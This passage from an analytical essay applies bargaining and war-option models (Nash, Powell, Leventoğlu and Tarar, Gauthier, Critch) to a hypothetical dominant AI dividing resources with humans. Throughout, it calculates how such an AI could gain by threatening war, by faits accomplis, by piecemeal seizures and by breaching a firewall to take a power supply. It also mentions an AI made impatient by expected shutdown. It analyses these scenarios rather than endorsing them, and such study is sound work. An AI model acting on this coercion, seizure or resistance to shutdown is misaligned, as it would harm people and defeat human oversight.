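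Diffractor's first proposal is to use a Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point and split the surplus equally from there. Each side's fallback must then be its best response to the other's if talks break down, which rules out options chosen only to frighten the other side. A second version uses a correlated equilibrium, in which the parties can coordinate their fallback choices through a shared random signal. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute, and any mixture of two of them is also one.

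In the running example, either rule would remove the ruinous attack and return the AI's share from 0.9 to 0.8, but not to 0.3, because the ordinary fight is the AI's best response if talks fail. The rules protect the prior boundary only when the AI would rather not fight. If fighting cost the AI 0.6 instead of 0.1, its war payoff would be 0.2, less than the 0.3 it already holds. Nash's theory would still let it threaten war and obtain 0.55, while an equilibrium fallback in which neither side attacks would leave it at 0.3.

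Diffractor presents the proposal as an open problem and points to two difficulties. First, a game can have many equilibria, and it is not clear how to choose one. In the example just given, war is also an equilibrium, because holding back does not prevent war if each side expects the other to attack. The AI could receive 0.3, 0.55 or something in between, depending on which equilibrium the parties fall back on. Second, with more than two parties, a group's fallback depends on whether the others unite against it, fight among themselves or act separately. Treutlein also finds that, with several parties, two may cooperate in a way that harms a third, and that in some games every agreement that leaves everyone at least as well off as in the Nash equilibrium gives some group a reason to break away.

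A commenter on Diffractor's post raised another objection, defending costly threats by appeal to functional and updateless decision theory, which recommend choosing the policy with the best overall results and sticking to it. An agent following such a theory could rationally decide in advance to drive straight in Chicken if talks failed, and would then do so, which means the ruinous attack might be a real prospect. But the commenter also accepted that these theories can make it reasonable to refuse to reward threats. Both sides can adopt firm policies under them, and the theories alone do not determine which side will back down.

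The same commenter noted that a party could gain by changing its preferences before the talks. If an AI came to prefer the ruinous attack to the ordinary fight, the attack would become its best response and Diffractor's rule would have to count it. The commenter did not consider this a very strong objection, because other rules may also give parties reasons to misrepresent or change their preferences.

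Another commenter suggested setting the disagreement point at whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. This would be the right rule for a forecast, but it is hard to apply when the parties always agree, because nobody sees what would have happened without a deal. The commenter therefore proposed looking at cases in which bargaining had failed, but there are none yet between humans and a dominant AI.

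### What makes a threat unfair

A threat may be wrong even if nobody carries it out. White (2015), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, imagines that Green warns Brown to stay out of Malibu or be sorry, and Brown stays away. Green has not hurt Brown, but most people would think she had done something wrong unless she had a special justification. White asks what the wrong is, and the same question would apply to an AI that obtained 0.9 by threatening an attack it never launched.

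Kalai and Kalai concede that the coco value can seem unfair in some settings. When neighbours share a lawn, it seems reasonable to pay the one who waters it. But if she owned the lawn and her neighbour only enjoyed looking at it, it might seem unfair for her to demand payment before watering it. The payoffs are the same in both cases; only the ownership differs. Judging fairness may therefore require knowing who owned what before the bargaining and how they came to own it, though the bargaining formula uses neither fact.

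### Buchanan and Gauthier on the starting point

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about the social contract, the agreement people might make to leave anarchy and live under common rules. The economist James Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, begins with people as they are, including their differences in strength. Without law, they spend part of their effort taking from others and defending what they have. This conflict produces a "natural distribution" of holdings, from which people can negotiate a constitution, according to a summary on the economics website Econlib. They begin with a "disarmament contract", in which they all agree to stop preying on one another, and then define rights and set up a state to enforce them.

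In the running example, the threat point of 0.7 and 0.1 is the nearest equivalent to the natural distribution. Both sides gain from peace, but the stronger side keeps its advantage in the contract. Buchanan accepts that the result could be harsh and might even resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for a little more than they could get under anarchy.

Buchanan holds that the terms of such a contract depend on real or perceived differences between individuals, and that what people expect to get by renegotiating limits the rights they will accept. By this standard, the humans' share of 0.7 would be insecure, since they could expect only about 0.2 from a new negotiation with the AI.

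The philosopher David Gauthier rejects this starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He tells a story about a society in which masters spend heavily on forcing slaves to work, and the slaves suffer from the force. Both groups would be better off if the slaves served willingly and the masters gave up their whips and chains. They make this bargain, but once the whips and chains are gone, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving, because the terms made sense to them only under a threat that no longer exists.

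Gauthier concludes that rational people will willingly keep an agreement only if its starting point excludes gains from coercion. He adapts a principle from John Locke, which forbids people to improve their position through dealings that make others worse off than they would have been without them. This principle would rule out both the ordinary fight and the ruinous attack as starting points for a fair bargain. It would also exclude from the status quo any holdings that either the humans or the AI had obtained by force.

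### When the stronger party keeps its force

Gauthier's argument depends on the masters in his story disarming. An AI that settled at 0.8 might keep the ability to fight. Humans would then have a clear reason to honour the settlement, because it gives them 0.2 and the war that would follow a refusal is worth only 0.1 to them. The slaves had the same reason to comply before the masters disarmed. As advice, Gauthier's argument therefore gives humans no reason to break the deal while the threat remains. It also gives the AI a reason not to disarm, because its terms might not survive if it did.

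Maintaining the threat uses resources. If staying ready to fight used up more than 0.1 of the resource, the AI would be left with less than 0.7 from the settlement and would do better to fight, provided that winning would end the need to stay ready. If humans would honour a settlement willingly, the AI would not have to stay ready, and it might accept a smaller share in return. But it would save only what readiness uses up, so an AI that could watch and deter humans with few resources would have little reason to offer them better terms.

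Gauthier's complaint about fairness remains even if the AI keeps the force to hold humans to the settlement. Their compliance out of fear would not make the terms fair, just as Brown's decision to stay out of Malibu does not show that Green was entitled to keep him out. Buchanan's starting point is the better guide to what a dominant party could obtain while it remains dominant, while Gauthier's is better for judging whether the other party would have any reason besides fear to honour the agreement.

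## Working out the settlement when failure leaves current holdings in place

If the status quo is the fallback, humans have no reason to accept less than 0.7, and the AI has no reason to accept less than 0.3. How long those shares last depends on whether either side could do better by fighting.

### When neither side can use force

Suppose first that neither side can take anything from the other. The fallbacks of 0.3 and 0.7 add up to the whole resource, so there is no surplus to divide and the Nash solution leaves the shares as they are. Any other division would make one side worse off, and that side would refuse it. The AI's 0.8 chance of winning a fight doesn't affect the result, because no fight can happen.

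Bargaining becomes worthwhile once the parties can gain something by cooperating. If cooperation adds 0.2, the total rises to 1.2. Each side gets its fallback plus half of the gain, so the AI ends with 0.4 and humans with 0.8.

To get these gains, the parties may have to move the boundary. Suppose humans own a stretch of desert that is worth 0.1 to them, and the AI could build solar-powered data centres there that would be worth 0.3 to it. The AI takes over the desert and gives humans electricity or medicines worth 0.2 in return. The AI goes from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, and humans go from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8. The boundary has moved in the AI's favour, but humans are better off and nobody has wronged them.

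The AI crossed the prior boundary in this settlement, but it respected the humans' entitlement, because it needed their consent and had to offer compensation they would accept. In the same way, Nash's Bill and Jack swapped most of their possessions without either violating the other's ownership, and a surgeon may cut a patient's skin with permission. A status quo point protects the right to refuse a change, but it still allows changes that both sides accept.

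### Powell's war-option model

A dominant AI could use force, so the pure status quo point leaves out something important. The war-option model puts it back without assuming that failed talks lead to war. In Powell's version, the bargaining goes as follows:

1. One side proposes a division.
2. The other side accepts it, rejects it or attacks. If it accepts, the division is permanent. If it attacks, the talks end in war.
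3. After a rejection, both sides enjoy their current holdings for another round, and the side that rejected the proposal makes the next one.
4. The talks continue until someone accepts or attacks, which may never happen.

Both sides care more about the present than the future. A discount factor, δ, expresses how much: a benefit that arrives one round later is worth δ times as much as one that arrives now. A patient party has a δ close to 1. If the AI holds q for t rounds and then gets a share x, its average payoff per round is

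(1 − δᵗ) × q + δᵗ × x.

While the talks continue, the AI keeps its current share, x, so by delaying it forgoes only the difference between x and what it could get in a settlement. Humans gain from delay if a settlement would reduce their share. If the talks end in war, the AI's war payoff, p − c_A, replaces x.

Suppose both sides know the odds and costs of war. If neither is dissatisfied, nothing changes. The AI might demand more and threaten war, but humans know that war would leave the AI no better off than it is now, so they can refuse. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, a more technical treatment of the same model, applies this reasoning to lawsuits. A plaintiff who would spend more on going to court than she expects to win can't credibly threaten to sue, so the defendant can keep his money.

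The two sides cannot both be dissatisfied. If they were, the AI's war payoff would exceed q and the humans' would exceed 1 − q, so the two war payoffs would add up to more than 1. But they add up to 1 − c_A − c_H, which is less than 1 because fighting is costly.

If the AI is dissatisfied, humans offer it a share equal to its war payoff, which is the smallest offer that prevents an attack. If they offered less, the AI would fight, and humans would get their own war payoff, which is smaller than the share they could have kept. In the running example, the AI holds 0.3 and its war payoff is 0.7, so humans concede 0.4, leaving the AI with 0.7 and themselves with 0.3.

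Under the threat-point formula, the AI got 0.8 because the two sides split the saving from avoiding war, but here humans keep all of it. The AI could reject the offer of 0.7 and ask for 0.8, but humans could refuse and offer 0.7 again. The AI would then have spent more time with only 0.3, and attacking would still be worth no more than 0.7.

The humans' cost of fighting does not affect this settlement. In the threat-point model, increasing this cost, c_H, from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the AI's share from 0.8 to 0.9. In Powell's model, the AI gets 0.7 in both cases, because the humans only have to offer the AI what war is worth to it.

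The settlement depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Powell allows for parties who value each extra unit less as they get more. Suppose the AI values a share at its square root, so that its current 0.3 is worth about 0.55 to it. War is still worth 0.7, so the AI is still dissatisfied, but a share of 0.49 would now satisfy it, leaving humans with 0.51 of the resource.

### When the boundary holds

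The prior boundary holds against the AI when

p − c_A ≤ q.

Humans must also accept the current division, which they will do if their war payoff is no more than 1 − q. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, combine the two conditions into p − c_A ≤ q ≤ p + c_H. The boundary therefore stays where it is if the current division lies in the bargaining range.

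The running example fails this test by a wide margin, since 0.7 is more than twice 0.3. For the boundary to hold, the AI's cost of fighting would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, or its chance of winning would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.4. With a cost of 0.5, the war-option model leaves the AI's share at 0.3, while the threat-point formula doubled it to 0.6.

The next table varies the AI's chance of winning and keeps its current share at 0.3 and both costs at 0.1.

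| AI's chance of winning | AI's share, threat point | AI's share, war option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Every change in the odds moves the boundary in the threat-point model, but in the war-option model the boundary stays at 0.3 while the AI's chance of winning is between 0.2 and 0.4. Above 0.4, the AI's share rises by 0.1 for each 0.1 added to its chance of winning, as in the threat-point model. In the top row, humans are the dissatisfied party and the AI makes the concession.

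Once the AI is dissatisfied, its current share no longer affects what humans must offer it. An AI that started with 0.1 or 0.6 would also end up with 0.7. Current holdings therefore protect humans completely until the AI is powerful enough to be dissatisfied, and not at all after that.

The condition depends on an assumption that may be hard to meet. Powell rules out military faits accomplis, in which one side seizes something and leaves the other to decide whether to go to war over it. In his model, any use of force to change the boundary leads directly to war. The lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* instead follow Fearon in assuming that one nation annexes territory and the other must accept the new border or declare war. On that assumption, the AI would take 0.9, whatever it held before.

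A fait accompli can therefore move a boundary that passes the test. When fighting costs the AI 0.5, it has nothing to gain from starting a war. But it could seize territory until it held 0.9, because humans would rather keep 0.1 than fight for an expected 0.1. To be safe, humans would need a way to ensure that a seizure would start a war even if they then preferred to back down.

### How the order of offers changes the terms

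When the AI is dissatisfied, the terms also depend on who makes the offers. Suppose the AI can make a final offer and attack if humans refuse it. Humans know that a dissatisfied AI would attack, so they accept any offer that gives them at least their war payoff of 0.1. The AI therefore gets 0.9, which includes the whole saving from avoiding war.

Making the final offer does not help an AI that is satisfied with its share. If fighting cost it 0.6, humans could refuse the offer, knowing that the AI would rather keep 0.3 than fight for an expected 0.2. The right to make the final offer changes how much a dissatisfied party gets, but does not remove the boundary.

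In Powell's game, the talks can go on forever and neither side has a final offer. Leventoğlu and Tarar point out that the timing of attacks gives the satisfied side, here the humans, almost the same advantage as a final offer would. A party can attack only when responding to the other side's proposal, so if humans refuse the AI's proposal, the AI has to wait a round before it can attack. Because humans can use this delay against it, the AI asks for less than its war payoff when it makes the first proposal. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a war payoff of 0.7, it asks for 0.66.

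Leventoğlu and Tarar change the rules so that a party can also attack when the other side refuses its proposal. In the running example, their formulas give the following shares for the AI when both sides are equally patient:

| Discount factor | AI's share if it proposes first | AI's share if humans propose first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

An impatient AI would rather fight than wait for the next round, so whoever proposes first can offer the other side its war payoff and keep the rest. A somewhat more patient AI can turn down a low offer and wait for its turn to propose, so humans have to offer it more. A very patient AI is in a weaker position when it proposes, because it can expect a reasonable offer in the next round and humans therefore worry less that it will attack if they refuse.

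The last row assumes that the parties behave the same way whenever they face the same situation. If they can also respond to what happened earlier, a patient AI that proposes first could end up with any share from 0.7 to 0.9. Leventoğlu and Tarar think the outcomes that favour the dissatisfied side are the most likely, so Powell's 0.7 is best read as the least a dissatisfied AI would get. The condition for the boundary to survive is the same in both versions.

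A dominant party might also choose the rules of the negotiation. Leventoglu (2011) studies bargaining in which one party has all the bargaining power and sets the procedure. In that case, the likelihood of war depends on what kind of information only one side has, and on which side has it.

Impatience can hurt the satisfied side too. Suppose the AI has a discount factor of 0.8 and humans have one of 0.5. By the formulas of Leventoğlu and Tarar, humans could settle at once by offering the AI 0.78, which would leave them 0.22. But they put so little weight on later rounds that they prefer to make an offer the AI will refuse, keep their 0.7 for one more round and then accept a settlement that gives the AI 0.9. Delay raises their discounted average payoff from 0.22 to 0.4 but lowers their long-run share from 0.22 to 0.1.

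Impatience can make war unavoidable if the parties keep their holdings while they fight. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) models wars that take time to finish, during which the disputed good stays divided between the parties. A side that expects to lose may still fight because fighting lets it keep its share for longer. War is more likely when the more patient side is powerful but has the smaller share during the dispute. An AI facing human institutions with short time horizons could be in that position.

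Suppose, for example, that a war takes one round, the AI holds 0.3 and humans 0.7 until it ends, and the odds and costs are those of the running example. If the AI's discount factor is 0.9, war is worth 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.65 to it. If humans' discount factor is 0.4, war is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.40 to them. These payoffs add up to 1.05, more than the whole resource, so no fixed division could satisfy both sides. They might do better with a deal that let humans keep their share for now and hand it over later, but the AI would have to trust them to do so.

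### Comparing the three models

The table below gives the settlement in the running example under each model, using Powell's rules for the war option. In the lower half, cooperation would add 0.2, which the parties would lose if they fought.

| Model | Gains from cooperation | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat point | None | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Status quo point | None | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| War option | None | 0.7 | 0.3 |
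| Threat point | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Status quo point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| War option (extension of Powell) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The war option gives an answer much closer to the threat point than to the status quo point, because this AI has a lot to gain from fighting. If the AI's cost of fighting were 0.5 and there were no gains from cooperation, the war option would give the same answer as the status quo point.

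The threat-point calculation with gains starts from the same war payoffs as before, 0.7 and 0.1. A settlement is now worth 1.2 in total, so the two sides split a surplus of 0.4 equally. The war-option calculation needs a different test of dissatisfaction when agreement brings gains. In that case, Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it would rather fight than accept the bargain it could get without force. That bargain would give the AI 0.4, less than its war payoff of 0.7, so humans raise their offer to 0.7 and keep the other 0.5.

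This last result extends Powell's model by assuming that war destroys the gains from cooperation. In his version, the winner takes the enlarged resource, including the gains, so war would be worth 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.86 to the AI. Humans would have to concede that much and keep only 0.34.

Trade can protect a boundary if war destroys the gains from trade, but it makes the AI more likely to attack if the winner captures them. In the first case, the boundary holds as an entitlement when p − c_A is no more than q plus half of the gains. Gains of 0.8 would be enough in the running example. The AI would get 0.7 by consent, the same as it could expect from fighting, and humans would get 1.1. In the second case, each extra 0.1 of gains adds 0.05 to what the AI gets from a peaceful bargain and 0.08 to what it expects from a war.

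The right assumption depends on what humans contribute. An AI that wanted skilled work or honest advice might get little of either from people it had conquered. If it wanted the output of a mine or a power station, it could probably get most of that without human cooperation.

### When humans do not know the AI's cost of fighting

In Powell's model, the two sides always reach a settlement if both know the odds of winning and the costs of fighting. War becomes possible when the side making the offer does not know how much it has to concede.

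Suppose humans know that the AI has a 0.8 chance of winning, but know only that its cost of fighting lies somewhere between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. Its war payoff could then be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. If humans offer a share x in that range, the AI attacks if its cost is less than 0.8 − x, which has a probability of (0.8 − x)/0.4. Humans get 0.1 if it attacks and 1 − x if it accepts, so their expected payoff is

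0.1 × (0.8 − x)/0.4 + (1 − x) × (x − 0.4)/0.4.

This is largest when x = 0.65. The AI accepts that offer if its cost is at least 0.15 and attacks otherwise, so the probability of war is 0.15/0.4 = 0.375.

| Offer to the AI | Probability of war | Humans' expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.200 |

Humans could rule out war by offering 0.8, which would satisfy even the most aggressive AI they might face, but this would usually be more than they needed to offer. They do better on average by offering less and accepting a substantial risk of war. The calculation assumes that humans lose a fixed 0.1 by going to war. If they stood to lose much more, they would offer more and run less risk.

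Powell shows that, in his model, a dissatisfied party never rejects a low offer and asks for more before going to war. Suppose the AI would make a counter-offer at any of several possible costs of fighting, and consider the lowest of these, at which it has the most to gain from fighting. Humans would know that the AI's cost was no lower than this, so they would never concede more than its war payoff at that cost. The AI would have to wait for something no better than it could get by attacking now, so it would attack. The same argument then applies to the next-lowest cost, and so on until no dissatisfied AI would make a counter-offer.

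The risk of war also depends on how closely holdings match power. If the AI already held 0.8 in this example, it would gain nothing from war whatever its cost, so the risk would be zero. If it held 0.7, it would attack if its cost were below 0.1, so the risk would be 0.25. The risk reaches 0.375 at a share of 0.65 and stays there for any smaller share, because humans would offer the AI 0.65 whether it held 0.6 or 0.3. A concession made in advance would therefore make war less likely only if it raised the AI's share above 0.65.

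Powell finds the same pattern when each side thinks the other's cost could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of war is then the gap between p and q minus the square of the gap, up to a gap of 0.5. It is 0.09 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.21 for a gap of 0.3, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a gap of 0.5.

In Powell's model, war is least likely when each state's share of the territory matches its power, whether the shares are equal or not. Powell set out to settle a dispute between those who thought peace was most secure when states were equally powerful and those who thought it was most secure when one state was much stronger. His result holds for any beliefs about costs, as long as neither side likes risk for its own sake. His finding that a larger gap between shares and power never makes war less likely is less general. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, he gives a counterexample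 in which the parties dislike risk and their situations are very different.

The pattern changes if the AI can present humans with a fait accompli. In the lecture notes on Fearon's model, the nation that moves the border does not know the other's cost of fighting, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. In that position, an AI with a 0.8 chance of winning and a cost of 0.1 would do best to take everything. Humans would fight only if their cost was below 0.2, so the probability of war would be 0.2. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.9, it would still take everything, but humans would fight only if their cost was below 0.1, so the probability would fall to 0.1. The AI's current share does not affect this risk. If the AI also did not know how humans rated their own chances, and considered every estimate equally likely, the probability of war would rise to 0.5.

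Leventoğlu and Tarar dispute that uncertainty must create a risk of war. They note that states often exchange several offers and settle peacefully. In the Agadir Crisis of 1911, Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and demanded all of the French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco. After further bargaining, Germany settled for considerably less without a war.

Their version of the model allows for this because the dissatisfied party can attack if the other side refuses its proposal, which gives it a reason to make one. In the example with an unknown cost, even the most aggressive AI would rather wait a round to receive 0.9 than attack at once for 0.8, provided its discount factor is at least 0.83. Leventoğlu and Tarar prove their result for two possible levels of cost and argue that it should also hold for a continuous range. They conclude that uncertainty leads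 to war only when something also makes a party impatient, such as slow communication or a leader's fear of losing office. An AI that expected humans to shut it down soon could be impatient for a similar reason.

Humans would have to concede a lot for peace on these terms. If both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, humans would have to offer the AI 0.84 to settle at once and would keep 0.16. The risky offer in Powell's version would give them 0.256 on average, so they might prefer to risk a war even when they could settle peacefully. Leventoğlu and Tarar's model also has solutions in which the satisfied side takes that risk, even when the AI is patient. But these solutions require the most aggressive AI to expect no share of the savings from peace if it waits, which Leventoğlu and Tarar consider unlikely.

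## Telling which disagreement point a case has

The threat-point, status-quo and war-option models can give very different settlements, so an analyst has to work out which one fits a given dispute. It helps to ask what happens the day after talks stall, whether the stronger side would gain by fighting, and what protects each side's holdings.

### The day after talks stall

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two versions of a game in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties want to settle because they dislike waiting; in the other, because each refusal risks ending the talks for good. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, both versions lead to the Nash solution, but with different disagreement points.

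*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) adds the case in which a party chooses to leave and take its best alternative.

| What could follow a refusal | How it affects the settlement |
|---|---|
| The talks drag on | Payoffs during the impasse are the disagreement point |
| An outside event ends the talks | Payoffs after the breakdown are the disagreement point |
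| A party chooses to leave | The value of leaving sets a floor under that party's share |

In the earlier example, two people divide $100, and one of them has an offer of $20 from someone else. If an outside event might end the talks and leave her with the $20, she gets $60 and her partner gets $40. If she can take the $20 whenever she likes, the split stays at 50–50, because her partner has no reason to fear that she will give up $50 to get $20. If the offer were $60, she would get $80 in the first case and $60 in the second.

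In the war-option model, war is this kind of choice. In the running example, the AI's war payoff guarantees it a share of at least 0.7, and humans keep the rest.

Many disputes combine delay with a risk of breakdown. Suppose the AI cannot start a war deliberately, but an incident could start one by accident. If both sides discount the future at a rate r and accidents happen at a rate λ, the AI's fallback is

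(r × 0.3 + λ × 0.7) / (r + λ),

and the humans' is the same average of 0.7 and 0.1. With r at 5% a year and λ at 1%, the AI's share in the settlement is about 0.38. With λ at 5%, it is 0.55, and with λ at 20% it is 0.7. This is one way to let both the status quo and the threat point affect the outcome, as Buoncristiani and colleagues proposed, and still get a single answer.

The source of the pressure to agree also affects how the parties share the surplus. If impatience is the only pressure, and one side discounts the future at 5% and the other at 10%, the more patient side gets two-thirds. If the risk of breakdown matters much more than impatience, they share the surplus equally.

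An observer who looks only at the first day of an impasse can misidentify the disagreement point, because the payoffs may not last. Barth (1991), in *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, studied a union whose strike pay runs out. Suppose a firm and its workers are dividing income worth 100, strike pay would be worth 40 if it lasted forever, and the firm earns nothing during a strike. A union that could strike forever would get 70, so the 60 its workers could earn in other jobs would not matter. But once the strike pay ends, the workers will leave unless the firm offers them 60, and both sides know this from the start.

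Barth shows that the wage is then a weighted average of 70 and 60, and the sooner the money runs out, the more weight falls on 60. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a strike fund that lasts six months gives a wage of about 60.2. The fund would have to last about 14 years to give 65. An analyst who saw a well-supported strike and ignored the workers' other jobs would predict far too high a wage.

The parties may also choose what happens during the impasse. A union that rejects an offer can strike, or it can keep working at the old wage. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* describes earlier models of wage bargaining in which rejecting an offer and striking are separate decisions. Because these models have several equilibria, some with delays and strikes before agreement, knowing a union's options after a refusal is not enough to predict which one it will choose.

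Finally, the rule that an option to leave only sets a floor depends on when a party can leave. It holds in face-to-face bargaining, where a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues contrast this with bargaining by telephone, where a party can make an offer and hang up if the other side refuses. Avner Shaked found that such a game has some equilibria in which the other side believes a "final" offer and others in which it does not. Binmore and colleagues also note that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, using a somewhat different model, reached very different conclusions about outside options.

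### Whether the stronger side would gain by fighting

If talks can stall without a war, the next step is to compare the stronger side's war payoff with what it would have during the impasse. Powell's condition for the boundary to survive rests on this comparison. If the war payoff is higher, the other side has to offer at least that much. Otherwise, the other side can ignore the threat, unless failed talks lead to war anyway or the stronger side has bound itself to fight. The threat point is the right disagreement point only in those two cases.

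Whether a side would gain from a fight depends on what it already holds as well as on its strength. An AI with a 0.9 chance of winning and a cost of fighting of 0.1 has a war payoff of 0.8, so it has nothing to gain if it already holds 0.85. If its chance of winning were only 0.5, humans would gain from a war, because they would hold 0.15 and expect 0.4 from fighting. The analyst therefore has to compare war payoffs with current holdings for both sides.

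The comparison can also miss a fight that neither side would choose on its merits. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that genuine commitments to take-it-or-leave-it positions are very hard to make, but parties sometimes try. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, backing down from a demand carries a penalty, and the parties do not know its size when they make their demands. The talks can then end in impasse, and a larger penalty does not always make this less likely. A government that has promised voters it will fight for a province might do so even if it would lose more by fighting than the province is worth.

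### What protects current holdings

A status quo point assumes that each side can refuse a deal and keep what it has. Critch asks what makes this assumption true. He starts by noting that games often have very many stable outcomes, especially when players can make commitments or meet repeatedly. Bargaining theory picks one, but its usual solutions need a fixed disagreement point.

People often take the disagreement point to be whatever a party would get by walking away. Critch objects that this amount may not be fixed, because what happens during the talks can change what happens afterwards. If one side in a business negotiation makes an unacceptable threat, the other side might have them arrested instead of going home. The amount is therefore fixed only if the party has a safe place to go. For many people this is their home, which norms against attacking others or interfering in their private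 lives help to keep safe.

Critch suggests looking for such protection in three places, in this order:

1. A physical boundary strong enough to let each party withdraw and use its own resources.
2. A social convention that protects the boundary.
3. A rule that the parties would have agreed to behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew anything about their own positions.

He adds that the parties might already have adopted the third kind of rule "acausally", meaning that each arrived at it by reasoning about what the other would choose, without any contact between them. He offers all this as research ideas. The difficulty arises when one party can breach the barrier.

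A physical barrier can help even if it protects only part of what a party holds. If humans could put 0.4 of the resource permanently out of the AI's reach, a fight would decide only the other 0.6. With the running example's numbers, a fight would then be worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.38 to the AI, down from 0.7. Under Powell's rules, humans would concede 0.08 instead of 0.4. If they could protect 0.5, a fight would be worth only the 0.3 the AI already has, and humans would concede nothing.

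A convention gives weaker protection, because a party that can overpower its victim may also be able to overpower whoever enforces the convention. In the running example, the AI would respect the boundary only if breaking the convention lowered its payoff by a further 0.4, for instance through lost trade. The penalties would also have to hurt the AI after it had won, when it might no longer need trading partners.

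The veil of ignorance is the weakest protection of the three. Suppose each party has an even chance of being the AI or the humans. With linear payoffs, keeping the present boundary is worth an average of (0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.5. The Nash division of 0.8 and 0.2 is also worth 0.5, and war is worth 0.4. Parties behind the veil would agree not to fight, but they would have no reason to prefer the present boundary to the Nash division.

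The case for the old boundary is stronger if bargaining from threats leads to an arms race. In the contest described earlier, arming left the AI with 0.64 and humans with 0.04, an average of 0.34. Behind the veil, a rule that made weapons useless for bargaining would be worth more than that to both parties. But once the veil is lifted, the AI knows that it is the stronger side, and keeping the rule means accepting 0.3 when it could expect 0.7 from a war. It would keep the rule only if it valued such agreements for their own sake. The veil is therefore more useful for judging whether terms are fair than for predicting them. In Critch's order, it comes up only after barriers and conventions have failed.

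In a comment under Critch's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests that a breach of boundaries may lead to another round of bargaining. If the parties cannot agree without one violating the other's boundaries, the encounter moves from trade towards conflict. They can then try to bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries, and if that fails, the conflict escalates further.

For example, an AI might break through a company's firewall and offer to withdraw in return for computing time. The company has already lost its private network, but it can still switch off the power. If the talks fail and the AI takes control of the power supply, the disagreement point in the next talks is whatever the staff can still protect by hand.

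Nesov thinks the process might continue until the parties can no longer judge which outcomes are good for them. He distinguishes this from destroying one of the parties, which would end the game before its conclusion. He also distinguishes violating someone's boundaries from making them worse off, because an AI could in theory ignore all of humanity's boundaries and still produce an excellent outcome for humans, though he considers this almost certainly impossible in practice.

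His sketch doesn't settle how much the early boundaries matter if both sides can see what comes later. If the AI could reach the last stage quickly and with few resources, humans would have little reason to expect the first boundary to shape the deal. But if each breach took a lot of time or resources, every boundary would give humans something to bargain with.

### Wars in which both sides keep their holdings for a while

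A long war combines the threat point with the status quo, because the parties keep benefiting from what they hold while they fight. Spaniel and colleagues' model of "stalling" wars includes both points as special cases. Only the odds of winning matter if the war ends at once, as in the standard model, while existing holdings decide the outcome if it never ends, as in models where the current policy stays in force when bargaining fails.

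The next table applies their formula to the running example. Each side has a discount factor of 0.9 and loses 0.1 per round of fighting.

| Length of the war | AI's war payoff | Humans' war payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ends at once | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 rounds | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 20 rounds | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Endless | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The AI's odds of winning are the same in every row. But if the war would last 18 rounds or more, the AI would do better to keep its 0.3 than to start a war. A weaker party that can hold out for a long time can therefore protect its boundary, even if it would probably lose.

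But peace can break down if the stronger party is much more patient than the weaker one. If humans instead have a discount factor of 0.6, the two sides' war payoffs add up to more than 1 for a war of 1 to 10 rounds, so no fixed division satisfies both. Peace is possible if the war would end at once or last at least 11 rounds. In the model, wars of middling length are the hardest to avoid. Spaniel and colleagues found that the problem remains when the parties can renegotiate during the war or after a peaceful settlement.

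They see the same pattern in Vietnam. The United States could keep South Vietnam in existence by fighting, which mattered to President Johnson's short-term political goals, while North Vietnam was prepared to wait. An analyst of such a war needs to know how long it would last and how patient each side is, as well as who would win. The relevant holdings are those each side would have during the war, which may differ from what it held before.

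### Seizures made without a demand

Sometimes a party takes what it wants without asking first. There are then no talks to fail, and the usual question of what each side would hold the day after failed talks has two possible answers, depending on whether the analyst counts holdings from before or after the seizure. Someone who looks at the case only after the seizure may mistake the seized territory for the status quo. The analyst has to start from the earlier holdings to explain the seizure, but any talks that follow will start from the new ones, as in Nesov's account.

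Asking whether the stronger side would gain from a war can also be falsely reassuring. An AI that would never start a war could still take what humans hold piece by piece if they preferred each loss to a general war, as with the fait accompli described earlier. The answer therefore depends on whether the victim would fight to reverse the seizure.

This would change if humans could defend each piece separately. Suppose the AI seized 0.05 of the resource and humans could fight over that piece alone, with a 0.8 chance of winning and a loss of 0.01 to each side from fighting. The fight would be worth 0.03 to humans and 0 to the AI. Humans could then credibly resist a small seizure, even though they would not start a general war over it.

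### A decision procedure

The following steps put the tests in order:

1. Fix a date before any seizure and record what each side held.
2. Work out what each side would receive if the talks stayed stuck, and for how long. Use these payoffs as the provisional disagreement point.
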